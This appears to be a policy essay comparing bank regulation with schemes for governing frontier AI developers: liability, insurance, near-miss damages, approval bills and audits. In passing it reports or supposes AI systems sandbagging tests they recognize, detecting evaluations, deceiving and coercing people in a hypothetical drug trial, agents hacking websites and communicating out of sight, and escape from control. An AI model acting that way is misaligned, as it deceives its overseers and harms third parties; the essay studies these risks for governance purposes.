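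Bankers object that capital is expensive. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, has warned that higher requirements would "greatly diminish growth." In the Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion*, Admati and Hellwig compare such complaints to those of a dye maker who has to stop dumping waste in a river. The ban costs him $2 million but is worth $20 million to other people. Calomiris thinks they underestimate the cost to borrowers if banks lend less. The pollution comparison fits the position in the table well, because that position loses money once everyone's gains and losses are added up, but it fits less well when a bank turns down a sound loan because it is short of capital.

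### Risk weights and how banks game them

If a bank needed the same capital for every asset, it could raise its expected profit by swapping safe bonds for risky loans. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, therefore gives each kind of asset a risk weight. If the requirement is 10% and a mortgage has a weight of 50%, a $100 mortgage counts as $50 and the bank needs $5 of capital for it.

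Large banks may calculate some risk weights with their own models, and Mehta notes that they game the system by choosing favorable assumptions. If a bank's model cuts the weight on that mortgage to 20%, the bank needs only $2 of capital. The Committee responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Banks can still gain by choosing favorable assumptions, but the floor limits how much.

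The largest banks must also hold extra capital, because their failure would hurt many people who never dealt with them. National supervisors can raise requirements during a lending boom, when losses are building up but few have appeared.

In September 2023 American regulators proposed stricter rules for large banks. Admati (2024) told them that the proposal was a step in the right direction but that the banking system needed much stronger rules. The regulators did not adopt the proposal in that form, and in November 2025 they relaxed a separate limit on the largest banks' leverage. Strict rules for AI developers could weaken in the same way once memories of an accident fade.

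### Bankers who could lose more than their shares

The best evidence that liability makes owners careful comes from nineteenth-century American laws on married women's property. Before these laws, a husband generally controlled his wife's property, and his creditors could often take it. States then passed laws that protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. A banker who married after his state passed such a law had less to lose if his bank failed than one who had married before it.

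*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880 whose managers had married before or after a law reduced husbands' liability. Banks whose managers had married after such a law borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. Reduced liability is a likelier explanation than other possible differences between the two groups, such as age, because the effect was strongest for the bankers whose liability the laws had reduced most. A 2018 version of the study identified these as men with wives from relatively wealthy families.

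Greater liability might have made bankers too timid to finance useful new technology. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues looked at whether about 1,000 manufacturers had adopted steam power, which required a large investment up front. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the bankers had married before or after a law that changed their liability.

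These results are compatible with the finding that banks whose chief executives owned more shares did worse in the 2008 crisis. Extra shares increase an executive's possible gains as well as losses, and the losses are limited because a share can't be worth less than zero. Greater liability increased the New England bankers' possible losses without increasing their possible gains.

Many American bank shareholders once had double liability. If their bank failed, they could lose their investment and owe roughly the same amount again. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* finds that switching to this rule changed how much banks in New York and Pennsylvania borrowed, and that banks with double liability tended to have fewer, larger shareholders. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* argues for reviving such rules because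 they would move extreme losses from deposit insurers to shareholders without restricting what banks may do. Making depositors rather than shareholders bear more of the loss could start a run, as it did at the British bank Northern Rock.

### How much AI developers would have to lose

A bank that lends $100 billion can lose at most about $100 billion on those loans, so enough capital can cover the whole loss. An AI developer can do far more damage than it could pay for. In the earlier example, an $800 billion developer's release carried a 1% chance of a cyberattack causing $5 trillion in harm. Even under the strictest possible capital requirement, which would ban all debt, the owners' money would cover only 16% of that harm.

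The owners would cancel the release, or pay $10 billion for testing that halved the risk, only if a catastrophe would cost them more than $1.98 trillion. Double liability would raise their possible loss to $1.6 trillion, so they would still expect to gain $3.8 billion from going ahead. The money would also be hard to collect. Anyone with an index fund that held the developer's shares could owe money for a cyberattack, and wealthy shareholders might sell their shares to people who couldn't pay.

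### Liability without proof of fault

These calculations assume that courts would make the developer pay. Under ordinary negligence law, victims usually have to show that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Suppose the victims had an even chance of winning, and the company would survive intact if they lost. The owners would then expect a catastrophe to cost them $400 billion on average, and would accept a risk of up to 4.8% instead of 2.4%.

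Under strict liability, victims would have to prove that the model caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), model legislation from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply this rule to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, counted per event or over any 12 months. A developer could not argue in its defense that its model acted on its own, or use contracts to shift liability to its customers. If several frontier developers helped build the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. A developer that let anyone download a model would remain liable for five years for catastrophes it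 could reasonably have foreseen.

Strict liability would bring the owners' limit back to 2.4%, but no lower, because it doesn't give the company any more money. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill also includes no insurance requirement.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That would include an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network without anyone asking it to. It is less clear whether the Act would cover Ball's cyberattack, in which the model does what a malicious user wants. Even if it did, the victims could collect no more than the developer had.

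Some advocates of strict liability would limit it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, follows the nuclear precedent and would make developers strictly liable up to a cap, with nobody else liable, so that insurers could cover the risk. He wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay, but doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. These two views now conflict for the largest developers, since Anthropic is worth over $1 trillion. With a $200 billion cap, the owners in the example would accept a risk of up to 9.1%, making them less careful than if bankruptcy were the only limit on their liability.

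### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could pay victims when a developer can't. But in his article on AI insurance, Trout found that even companies with several very large policies have at most about $20 billion of cover, or 0.4% of the $5 trillion loss. All the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers came to about $1.1 trillion, or 22% of the loss.

Trout is therefore more interested in what insurers could prevent than in what they could pay. He proposes that the few companies at the frontier carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological, chemical and nuclear harm, which insurers normally leave out. Nor could a developer buy the policy from an insurance company that it owned itself, since that insurer would have little independence to demand changes. (The AI insurer that employs Trout,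 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could benefit from such a law, though it did not fund the research.)

Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects few would offer much more than $500 million. To fill the gap, he would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

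A mutual insurer returns any surplus to its members, so they all gain from preventing accidents. Members also understand the technology and can put pressure on a careless member. Trout notes that most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Specialist insurers can also make an industry safer. For example, the company that insures American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more for those with worse engineering ratings.

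An insurer's incentive to demand testing still depends on the size of its policy. An insurer with a 1% chance of paying out $2 billion expects to lose $20 million. Halving that risk would save it $10 million, so it has no reason to demand the $10 billion of testing. The developer's owners already value that testing at $4.1 billion, so if they have judged the risk correctly, the insurer adds almost nothing to their caution.

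Insurance would help more if the owners were wrong about the risk. An owner who believes the chance of disaster is one in a million might reconsider if $2 billion of cover cost $200 million a year, or 10% of the amount insured. An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer until it fixes a known weakness, and a mutual can pay for safety research that no member would fund alone because its rivals would benefit too. Trout concludes that these problems matter more than developers' inability to pay. He also thinks that disasters above a certain size require much the same precautions. If so, a developer's precautions against a $2 billion cyberattack might also prevent a $5 trillion one.

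Research on pollution insurance gives him some support. Trout cites studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution did little good or made companies more careless, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to reduce accidents.

### Pricing a risk with no history

Insurers normally base prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, because insurers have struggled to judge companies' cybersecurity. If insurers charge both developers the same price, neither can lower its premium by being safer.

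Trout replies that insurers can require specific precautions even when they can't price them, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. Insurers can also charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale, which at least discourages developers from spreading a dangerous product too widely.

He also looked at how insurers had priced other rare disasters. In 2017 two cyberattacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but cyber insurers paid out only 32% of that year's premiums in claims. Life insurers, which plan for pandemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses. The September 11 attacks also surprised insurers, and many then stopped covering terrorism.

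Trout concludes that insurers do reasonably well with risks they have thought about. That is encouraging for AI-assisted cyberattacks, which many people have thought about, but less so for a disaster nobody has imagined. Cyber insurers had also protected themselves by excluding many of the worst outcomes from coverage, and Trout's proposal would forbid such exclusions.

AI losses may also come all at once. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. A flaw in one model could affect thousands of insured businesses on the same day. Trout and colleagues think ordinary AI insurance coverage could reach billions of dollars per customer by 2030, but the worst catastrophes would need a mutual insurer, new liability rules and government support.

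### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets and pays them a high return. If the disaster happens, the money covers losses and the investors don't get it back. Victims can therefore be paid even if the company responsible for an accident is bankrupt.

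AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, for a total of 10% to 14%. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is at most 0.1% of the $5 trillion loss.

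Developers that independent raters judged safer would pay investors a lower rate. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if its rate fell from 14% to 10%, which is tiny compared with the $20 billion it might earn from a single risky release.

The bonds also need a clear test of when to pay out. Waiting for a court judgment could take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would be quicker to confirm but might not correspond to the harm that victims suffered. An AI disaster would also probably reduce the value of investors' technology shares at the same time, a problem that hurricane bonds mostly avoid.

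Supporters hope that bond prices would show how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Trout and colleagues are skeptical because developers know much more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to assess the models before the bonds could be sold.

### Making rivals pay

AI developers have far more money than insurers are willing to risk on them. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay a larger share, based on a formula that might include their computing power and AI revenue. Friedman modeled the proposal on the state guaranty funds for failed insurers.

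If there were five developers worth $800 billion each, the one responsible for the $5 trillion cyberattack would pay $800 billion and the other four would together pay up to $3.2 trillion. Victims could in principle recover 80% of their losses, although share prices would collapse if all five companies had to raise the money at once.

The owners of the company planning the release would still want to go ahead, because they would lose the same $800 billion as before. But the other four companies would now expect to lose $32 billion between them. Halving the risk would be worth $16 billion to those four and $4.1 billion to the company planning the release, so the five together would have good reason to pay for the $10 billion of testing.

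That requires the developers to reach an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps form a mutual insurer. He suggests an explicit exemption from competition law, which might otherwise restrict this cooperation. The exemption would have to be narrow, since companies that meet to discuss safety could also use the meetings to fix prices or keep out competitors.

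Friedman argues that making rivals share liability need not encourage a developer to take more risk, because all the developer's own money can be used first. The rivals would then pay only for harm that would otherwise fall on the public. He would allow exceptions for a developer whose survival mattered to safety, which would weaken this protection. He also acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable.

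Rich companies might also pay for the mistakes of small ones. A startup worth $1 billion can cause a $5 trillion disaster, and it has much less to lose than a rich company. Established developers would have good reason to watch such a startup, but they would also have an excuse to deny it chips or cloud computing.

### The government as insurer of last resort

If AI caused a $5 trillion loss, only a government could pay most of it. American nuclear plants already have layered cover. According to Trout and colleagues, ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million after an accident, plant owners together pay the next $13 billion, and the government steps in for losses above that. The same amount of private cover for AI, about $13.5 billion, would pay 0.27% of the $5 trillion loss.

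Free government cover would encourage charity hazard, so *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes charging developers a fee before they train a powerful model. In the example, the government would expect to pay 1% of the $4.2 trillion that the company couldn't cover, so a fair fee would be $42 billion. With that fee, the owners would expect to lose $30.2 billion on the release, the same amount as society as a whole, and would cancel it. Testing that halved the risk would cut the fee by $21 billion, which would also give the owners a strong reason to pay for the testing.

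The 1% is hard to work out. Trout would survey experts, including developers, and ask each to predict the others' answers. The survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. Developers have a reason to understate their own risk, so Trout would rely mainly on independent experts and could leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

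Honest experts can still be wrong. If they put the risk at 0.1% when it was actually 1%, the fee would be $4.2 billion and the release would go ahead.

The table shows how much each scheme would add to the $800 billion that the developer could pay by itself.

| Scheme | Most it would add | Share of the $5tn loss | Would it stop the 1% release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds at first | $0.5bn | 0.01% | No |
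| Trout's minimum insurance | $2bn | 0.04% | Only if the insurer refused cover |
| Largest commercial cover | $20bn | 0.4% | Only if the insurer refused cover |
| Double liability | $800bn | 16% | No |
| Friedman's shared liability | $3,200bn | 64% | If the rivals intervened |
| Government cover with a fair fee | $4,200bn | 84% | Yes, if the fee reflected the true risk |

### Safety buffers in place of money

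Mehta borrows the structure of bank capital rules but doesn't ask developers to set aside money. A developer with a riskier model would have to test it more and accept tighter limits on how it is used. Mehta would start with models that developers use for their own work, so governments would have to extend the scheme later to cover a cyberattack by a customer, the case Ball discusses.

His closest equivalent to risk-weighted assets is a measure of how much damage a model could do, which multiplies three numbers:

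blast radius = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, with 1 being the score of the most autonomous or most widely connected system in the industry. A second measure counts hours of testing and gives less weight to hours from testers who work for the developer or have limited access to the model. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

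Mehta gives the example of an imaginary research assistant, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and used by about 400 of the developer's staff. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, because it can write to software that other products depend on. Multiplying the training calculations by autonomy and reach gives a blast radius of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the regulator uses the highest plausible values for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the blast radius to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier. A developer that hides information is therefore likely to face tighter rules.

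The model has had 1,680 hours of testing, but most of them count for little.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000. The model also scores 0.62 for consistent behavior, below the required 0.75, because it becomes less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The developer would have to restrict the model's network connections, stop it from writing to the shared software, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

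Mehta's thresholds are only illustrations, but they show how developers might game such a scheme. This developer could make up the missing 412 hours with 1,373 more hours from its own team, or about nine months' work for one person. Mehta would give less credit for tests that repeat earlier ones. He also proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach. Developers would publish both their own figures and the standard ones, so that outsiders could see any gap.

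Measuring models against the rest of the industry also means that a model's rating can fall when the model hasn't changed. If competitors built much more autonomous systems, the research assistant's highest plausible autonomy might fall from 0.85 to 0.60. Its blast radius would then fall to 4.5 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier just as the industry was becoming more dangerous. Mehta would also tighten the rules whenever capabilities across the industry grew quickly, which might offset this.

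Rules like these can protect large companies from competition, since a startup may not be able to afford the audits. Mehta would give small developers lighter requirements and reserve the strictest for companies whose failure would affect the whole industry. That makes sense if only large companies can build dangerous models, but regulators would have to keep checking whether this is still true.

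Mehta also considers the objection that his scores could give false assurance because they are estimates built on other estimates. He replies that developers and governments should first test the scores in trial exercises and drop any that don't work. Bank capital rules gave similar false assurance before 2008, when banks held little or no capital against "super-senior" mortgage slices. A developer whose model received a low blast-radius score might likewise give the model more access and watch it less closely.

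## The view that banking's remedies fail when harm cannot be repaired

Some people think the comparison with banks makes the AI problem look too easy. Clawbacks, capital requirements and liability mostly depend on someone paying after a loss, or on the fear of having to pay. Payment requires a survivor to receive the money, a payer who has enough, and a court or government that can enforce it. All three still existed in 2008, but none would remain after human extinction. A permanent loss of control over AI might leave survivors, but probably no court with power over whatever had taken control.

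In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable." He also applies the term to disasters that stop the legal system from working, and to those that cost more than any company or insurer could pay, such as the death of a million people. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters of these kinds. If he is right, rules that only compensate victims leave most of that harm unaddressed.

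Weil points out in the magazine Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets. The developer in the earlier examples, worth $800 billion, would lose that amount whether its model did $1 trillion of damage, did $5 trillion or killed everyone. Its owners would die in the last case, but their deaths would be a tiny part of the loss, as explained in the discussion of shared fate.

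### Losses that end the future

Economists usually study losses from which people recover. In his lecture on human extinction, which the Australian Treasury published, Andrew Leigh describes the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve. A recession or a war puts a dent in the curve, and extinction erases everything to the right. He expresses the difference with a standard formula for welfare over time:

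W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is the well-being it brings, and ρ is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterward. A recession lowers c_t for a few years, but extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently.

A recession that cuts output by 5% for five years costs a quarter of one year's output. If output would otherwise stay level, a 2% discount rate makes all future output worth 50 years of current output, so losing it would be 200 times as bad as the recession. At 5%, future output is worth 20 years of current output, and losing it would be 80 times as bad. Leigh thinks rates that high make little sense for human lives, since at 5% one life today would outweigh 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

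Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, went further with four co-authors in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They argued that nobody should accept a risk of ruin, meaning a total and irreversible loss, for the sake of ordinary benefits. Suppose a gambler keeps staking everything on a bet with a 99% chance of a 50% gain and a 1% chance of losing it all. The average gain is 48.5% a round, but the gambler has a 63% chance of being broke after 100 rounds and a 99% chance after 500. A bank that gambles like this ruins itself, but other banks carry on. Taleb and his co-authors reserved their rule for harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone.

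Repeated risks don't make ruin inevitable, however, if they shrink fast enough. If the first release of a dangerous AI model carries a 1% risk of extinction and each later release carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% no matter how many releases there are. So the ruin argument is much stronger against developers who would take the same risk with every new model than against those whose models quickly get safer.

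Refusing to build AI might also carry a risk of ruin, if AI could have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of such a catastrophe over the coming century, and AI is only one of the possible causes. If every choice carries some risk of ruin, people can't choose by ruling out all such risks and have to compare probabilities. They also have to agree on which risks count as ruinous. Taleb and his co-authors include genetically modified crops, but many biologists disagree.

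*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the less demanding argument that international law already obliges governments to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists don't agree on how large it is. That is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before acting, but it doesn't settle how much a country should give up to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

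### What bank regulators can rely on

Mehta bases his safety buffers on bank capital rules, but he lists several places where the analogy fails, including accounting. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, so an auditor who finds $5 billion of worthless loans knows that the bank has overstated its equity by $5 billion. No equivalent accounting rule exists for AI capability. A model that fails a test of whether it can write a computer virus may lack the ability or may be holding back, and Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform on tests they recognize.

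Markets also help bank regulators, because lenders and shareholders keep repricing a bank's risk. Investors reprice AI companies too, but only for what they themselves might lose, and no investor could collect on a correct bet that humans will go extinct.

Mehta adds that credit booms last for years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or months. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, agents could complete tasks about 23 times as long after the 18 months a new law might take to come into force.

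The last difference is that AI has no lender of last resort. An emergency loan like AIG's wouldn't stop a dangerous AI system that was already spreading, so Mehta concludes that precautions matter more in AI than in banking.

Bank regulators have also had many failures to learn from. The Basel rules are in their third major version, and Britain could base its four-year deferral of bonuses on data about when bad outcomes had come to light. Nobody could collect such data on extinctions. But governments don't always learn from repeated warnings. Leigh notes that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all came before COVID, yet many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment in early 2020.

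### Damages for near misses

Weil's solution is for courts to award punitive damages against a developer when its AI system causes an accident that could have been much worse. These damages would go beyond the victims' own losses to reflect the risk of a catastrophe.

In his example, an AI system runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. The victims can sue because they are alive and the developer is solvent. But the developer could not have been sure beforehand that a system willing to do this would cause no greater harm.

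Let L be the unrecoverable harm, p its probability, and q the probability of a related accident that a court can deal with. The developer should face an expected cost of pL. Because it pays only if the related accident happens, the extra damages D must satisfy qD = pL, so D = pL/q.

Suppose L is $80 trillion, p is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 in 100. The extra damages are then $800 billion, which would take the developer's whole value before it had paid the victims anything for their injuries. The developer's expected cost from the extra damages is 1% of that, or $8 billion. Testing that halved both probabilities would save the developer $4 billion and reduce the expected harm to everyone else by the same amount.

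| Chance of unrecoverable harm | Chance of a related accident | Extra damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | $80bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $800bn |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $8tn |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $8tn |

The developer could not pay the amounts in the last two rows. With L at $80 trillion, the scheme works fully only if the accident is at least 100 times as likely as the catastrophe. $80 trillion is a very low figure for extinction, at $10,000 per living person. At $1 million per life, as in the earlier example, L would be $8,000 trillion, and the accident would have to be at least 10,000 times as likely. Bankruptcy still limits how much the developer can pay, but with near-miss damages it pays while someone is still alive to collect the money.

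Juries would have to estimate these probabilities after hearing from rival experts. Weil thinks their mistakes would matter little as long as they were right on average, but that isn't quite true if the company can't pay the largest awards. Suppose half of juries would award $80 billion and half $1,520 billion. The average is the correct $800 billion, but the developer has no more than that, so it would pay only $440 billion on average. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a fixed formula instead, in which damages rise with the number of items an accident matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers that formula arbitrary.

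In his paper on government insurance, Trout objects that near-miss damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. He also doubts that courts could find enough related accidents, or that such an indirect signal would make developers more careful. Weil agrees about the legal difficulty. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they have no precedent for basing them on injuries that never occurred. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. A legislature could also announce the damages in advance, and expecting to pay them can make a developer careful before any accident happens.

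### When no near miss comes first

Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few near misses. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, worried about an AI system capable enough to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Weil replied that some dangerous systems would be too short-sighted to hide, and that others might act early because further training could change their goals. His reply is more convincing if capabilities improve gradually, because weaker systems would then probably fail in visible ways first. If one new model were far more capable than any before it, the first serious failure could be irreparable. Weil also says in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that if AI improved very suddenly, the early lawsuits would not finish in time to influence developers.

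Developers might also learn to prevent only the accidents that get them sued. Suppose a quick fix cuts the chance of the smaller accident from 1% to 0.1% but leaves the risk of extinction unchanged. If courts still set damages at $800 billion, the developer's expected cost falls from $8 billion to $0.8 billion. If the courts noticed the fix and applied the formula correctly, they would raise the damages to $8 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil would therefore base the damages on how much the precautions that prevent the accident would also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. The rule is sensible, but a court would need to understand the model well to apply it.

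Some accidents that might count as near misses have already happened. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Other OpenAI agents broke into a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board for one another. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the German incident for weeks without disclosing it. Victims can't sue over an accident they don't know about. A jury would also have to decide how close agents that can take over a website are to escaping human control for good, which is far from clear.

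A reporting rule can cover near misses. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a draft federal law, unlike two state laws, would not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. But the draft leaves out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which might be the most useful warnings.

Weil still wants lawsuits to be the main tool for governing AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that they should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives. But he told Filan that governments would need other tools for dangers that are unlikely to produce near misses.

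### Approval before release or training

A government that can refuse permission doesn't have to collect any money. Refusal stops a $1 billion startup as effectively as a $1 trillion company, and it can prevent extinction as well as smaller disasters.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major bills that would give the government this kind of power, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

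| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Withhold the approval an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

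Approval before public release might come too late to prevent irreparable harm, because a model could escape or help build a more dangerous successor while only its developer's staff are using it. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, require human oversight and limit the resources that go into developing new models. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

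Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go further. It would permanently ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI that far surpasses humans at almost everything, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban is the closest policy to what the ruin argument supports.

### Outside auditors

Audits have moved faster than legislation. Under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December a White House task force gave the companies until December 31 to do so. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after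 the companies are supposed to have hired their auditors.

An auditor chosen and paid by an AI developer has a reason to be lenient, as the rating agencies did before 2008. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits. The groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models.

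Supporters of private auditors say that competition would keep them up to date. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, as favoring a market of independent verifiers because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. But competition among rating agencies improved their service to the banks that paid them, which wasn't what investors needed. A regulator could avoid this problem by assigning auditors to developers and paying the auditors from a common fee. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside the companies, so developers wouldn't choose their own examiners.

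### Shutdown plans and promises to pause

Since the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the largest American banks have had to write "living wills", which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without a rescue. Mehta proposes similar plans for shutting down or retiring dangerous AI models. Writing one would force a developer to find out who depends on the model. If a hospital used the model to schedule surgery, the plan would have to provide a substitute. Otherwise the developer might hesitate to turn off a dangerous model for fear of harming patients.

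The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The European Union already requires a way to stop some AI systems safely, but Druzin and colleagues call the practical value of such measures debatable. A switch at the developer's data center would not stop a stolen copy, and an escaped system might have copied itself elsewhere. Mehta proposes exercises that simulate a theft from inside a company, or tampering with a model's training, and measure how quickly people respond. Such drills could show that a plan was too slow, but not that it would work against a system more capable than its operators.

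A shutdown plan also needs someone willing to use it. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause or halt in some circumstances. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports, as Mehta notes. These give outsiders more information but don't commit the company to stopping.

A developer that promises to pause alone stands to lose more as competition grows, because a rival may take the market in the meantime. Like a government's promise not to rescue lenders, this promise is easiest to make when nobody expects to have to keep it soon. A law could make all American developers pause at once, so that none lost customers to a domestic rival, but foreign developers could carry on. Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act would ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara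 Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Cost, abuse of power and ignorance

Tests before release will sometimes block safe models. Suppose one release in 100 would cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. For every 100 releases, the test would prevent $4.5 trillion of harm on average and block about ten safe models. If each blocked model would have earned $20 billion, blocking them would cost roughly $200 billion, and more once the benefits to users are included, so the test is clearly worthwhile. If only one release in 10,000 were that dangerous, the test would prevent $45 billion of harm per 100 releases and still cost about $200 billion.

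The balance changes if the harm is extinction, valued here at $8,000 trillion. The same test would then prevent $72 trillion of expected harm even if only one release in 10,000 were dangerous. People who disagree about approval before release may therefore agree about its costs but disagree about whether AI could kill everyone. The example also assumes that the test works. A dangerous model could pass if it detected the test and did not show dangerous behavior during it, and the public would then bear the cost of the test without being protected.

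A regulator with power over every major developer could also misuse it. Mehta warns that officials might spy on companies' capabilities, demand hidden access to their models or punish developers who had fallen out of political favor. He would limit what data the regulator collects and how it may use them, let companies challenge decisions in court, and make the regulator's powers expire unless legislators renewed them. However, court challenges could also let a developer delay an urgent order.

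Companies may instead gain too much influence over the regulator. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

The regulator may also know too little to use its powers well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. It also says that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Weil doubts that Congress knows better than OpenAI how to make AI safe, and he prefers liability because it leaves that problem to the companies.

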